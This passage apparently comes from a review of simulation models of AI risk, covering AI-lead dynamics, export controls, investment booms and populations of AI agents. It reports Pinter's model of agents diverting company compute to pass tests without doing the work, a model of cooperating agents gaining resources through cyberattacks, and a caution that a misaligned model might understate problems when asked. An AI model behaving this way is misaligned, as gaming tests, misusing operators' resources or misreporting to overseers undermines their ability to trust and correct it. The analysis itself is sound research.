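The length of the head start hardly affected whether the lead faded, which happened in 20 to 24 percent of runs in every group. But when the lead grew, a longer head start made it larger. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs reaching the 100-fold gap rose from 46 percent with a 3-month head start to 62 percent with a 24-month one. This is because in the equations, whether a gap grows depends on the links between the leads, and its initial size affects only how soon it gets large.

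The 51 percent depends on the range chosen for λx, so it is not an estimate of how likely such dominance is. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made about 62.5 percent of the draws positive. When λx is positive, better AI speeds up its own improvement by more than the follower can catch up, and in this model the lead grows whatever the other parameters are. Of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. Roughly 78 percent of the runs with a positive λx reached that gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest.

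The top of the range is itself based on a guess. Sytsma assumed that automating AI research would speed up software progress fourfold, that half of this progress matters for technology in general, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the advantage after others copied it. If the leader kept a tenth instead, the same calculation would put the top of the range near 0.2, and the headline share of positive draws would fall to only about 41 percent, with no change to the equations.

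Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips, infrastructure and research. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each prevented the 100-fold gap.

| Response | AI speeds up its own progress (λx positive) | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
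| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 1% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

The last column is based on only about 80 runs. In these simulations the lagging economy restricts the leading one, which is the reverse of American chip controls on China. They therefore don't measure how well a leader can use export controls to protect its position.

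The weakest assumption behind the largest gaps is that the model's numbers never change. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's income would probably try harder to copy the leader than one slightly behind. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that nobody loses control of it, so it leaves out the central danger in Gan's model.

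### Export controls, investment booms and populations of agents

Another published set of equations deals with American export controls directly. It links the strength of the controls (X), Chinese investment in technology (Y) and a split in the world's technology system (Z):

X′ = a(Z) − b(Y)

Y′ = c(X) − dY²

Z′ = e(X, Y)

In the model, tighter controls prompt China to invest more, which undermines the controls. The cost of this investment rises steeply as it grows. The equations capture the argument that controls encourage Chinese chipmaking, but they have no term for chips that China already owns, so they cannot show the lag between a ban on imports and a shortage of chips. The published version describes the functions a, b, c and e only in words, so readers cannot work out from it how strong each effect has to be.

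*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) is mainly about AI agents that use a company's computing power for something its owners did not intend, such as passing a test without doing the work. When agents do this on a large scale, they raise the risk of an economy-wide loss. In an extension of the model, households build up AI capacity by saving. A loss leaves them with less to save, so the stock of AI capacity shrinks. Useful AI work then becomes scarcer and more valuable, and agents divert less of it. This correction weakens as saving rebuilds the stock. Pinter leaves open whether private investors would build too much AI capacity in this version.

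Investment can overshoot. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models the supply of a technology, the demand for it and the money invested in it. Sales attract investment, investment adds to supply, and supply uses up demand, which takes time to recover. Depending on the parameter values, the market can settle down, move in regular cycles or swing chaotically between boom and bust. The values used are meant to illustrate these patterns, not to forecast when AI investment might fall.

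In *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), the stock is a population of AI agents. It gains resources through successful attempts, such as cyberattacks, and loses members to defenders. If the agents work alone, the population grows only if each agent is capable enough. If they cooperate, additions exceed losses once the population passes a critical size. Suppose defenders remove 20 percent of the agents every month, while each agent's monthly additions equal 0.1 percent of the population. A population of 190 agents shrinks, because it gains about 36 a month and loses 38, while a population of 210 gains about 44 and loses 42, and grows by more each month. A company that tested 50 agents and found them harmless could therefore be wrong to expect the same of 500 identical ones. The paper recommends deploying larger groups gradually and testing at each size.

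In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) also derive three indicators of AI risk from biological models of populations and ecosystems. The indicators are meant to let governments judge risk without predicting exactly what an AI system will do.

*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to public trust. Controversies reduce trust in an AI system, and lower trust leads to more controversies. The system recovers if each round is weaker than the one before. For example, if each round has 80 percent of the effect of the last, the total damage is five times the original shock. At 100 percent or more, the damage never stops growing. The model uses the working hypothesis that people influence one another's trust in AI much as they influence one another's trust in other people.

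Nagaraj and Lee, whose work on prevention and detection appeared in the previous section, trace their equations for attackers and defenders to models of arms races from the Cold War and earlier. In those models, each side's stock of weapons increases with the other side's stock and decreases with the cost of its own. Nagaraj and Lee's model also has a boundary between starting points that let defenders contain the threat and those that lead to a runaway.

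### What the models have in common

Most of these models have a threshold near which small differences lead to very different outcomes. The threshold usually depends on how strong a reinforcing loop is relative to whatever limits it. The table separates conclusions that follow from a model's structure from those that depend on its specific numbers.

| Model | Follows from the structure | Depends on the numbers |
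|---|---|---|
| Gan | Lasting safety knowledge protects more if it comes earlier | The fall from 75% to 51%, and whether research or customers should pay |
| WillPetillo and colleagues | A limiter without delay stops growth only if it responds more strongly than growth does | When growth stops, and at what level |
| Sytsma | A lead can grow although each part of it would fade alone | How often the leader gets 100 times as rich |
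| *Ecology of AI Agents* | Cooperation can create a critical population size | What that size is |

Even conclusions that depend only on a model's structure hold only if that structure is right. In Gan's model, for example, the advantage of early safety work shrinks if knowledge goes out of date quickly, as many safety tests do.

Several models also favour acting early. The company in Gan's model does best when it spends heavily on safety at the start, and Bova and colleagues' model of dangerous-capability tests also favours early spending. In Sytsma's runs with self-accelerating AI, a strong version of full-stack denial prevents the 100-fold gap about a quarter of the time if the follower acts very early, twice as often as when it waits for a fivefold gap.

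This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models are built on the assumption that something dangerous or advantageous compounds over time, which gives an early change longer to take effect. If AI progress slowed by itself, the disadvantage of waiting would shrink in all of them. Agreement would be stronger evidence if models with different assumptions about growth reached the same conclusion. Jones and Aschenbrenner, who start from different assumptions about what people value, do not reach the same conclusion.

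The models also define the problem differently. Sytsma models who gets rich and leaves out loss of control, while Gan focuses on avoiding loss of control and reduces the rival to a 12-month deadline. A government that followed Gan's advice to slow research could end up on the wrong side of Sytsma's threshold. Neither model shows how to trade one risk against the other.

### Does simulation create false precision?

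Critics of such models object that turning a poorly understood idea into a number makes it look settled. "Public grievance" and "safety knowledge" have no agreed units, but a simulation has to assign them values and then project them forward as smooth lines. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) describes a review by Jascha Bareis and colleagues of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. The reviewers found many bold but unsupported claims, including growth models and speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points.

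In *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact*, Moosavihaghighi's simulation suggests that without intervention the expansion of DeepSeek may raise American unemployment to 6.5 percent. This is the kind of result that worries critics, because the figure looks as precise as a measurement but depends on a long chain of assumptions about how one company's cheap models affect a whole labour market.

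The AI Safety Camp team replies that building a model had the opposite effect on them. They had to state exactly what they meant before the computer could calculate anything, which made assumptions they had never examined "visible and uncomfortable". They ended up with a longer list of things they didn't know. They see the diagram of causes as the product, and the simulation mostly as a way to check that the diagram makes sense. They contrast this with the view that the forecast is the product and the diagram is a means to it.

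Their reply is convincing about the people who build a model, but less so about everyone else, because a minister who reads a summary sees the line on the graph and not the arguments behind it. The second view also lowers the standard a model has to meet. If its output is not meant as a forecast, a wrong output counts against the model only when somebody can say which cause it left out.

Sytsma responds to the same objection by using wide ranges, arguing that these avoid "artificial precision". Ranges represent uncertainty better than a single guess, but the results can still look more precise than they are. Readers may take "51 percent of runs" to mean a 51 percent chance, although the figure mostly reflects how much of one range lies above zero.

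Pinter chose numbers in a more unusual way, by asking leading AI models for plausible values. Their central answers imply that agents would divert relatively little computing power for now. Pinter calls this exploratory and says that measuring AI misalignment properly would need a careful statistical design. The answers are also questionable evidence, because a misaligned model might understate the problem.

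Varying the inputs answers the objection better than changing the number of decimal places. Gan's advice to spend early on safety is the same whether the assumed probability of catastrophe is 75 or 25 percent, so a reader can use it without believing either figure. But the advice about who should pay can reverse if capability research starts with 65 percent of the computing power instead of 50, so a regulator would need to see a company's accounts before acting on it.
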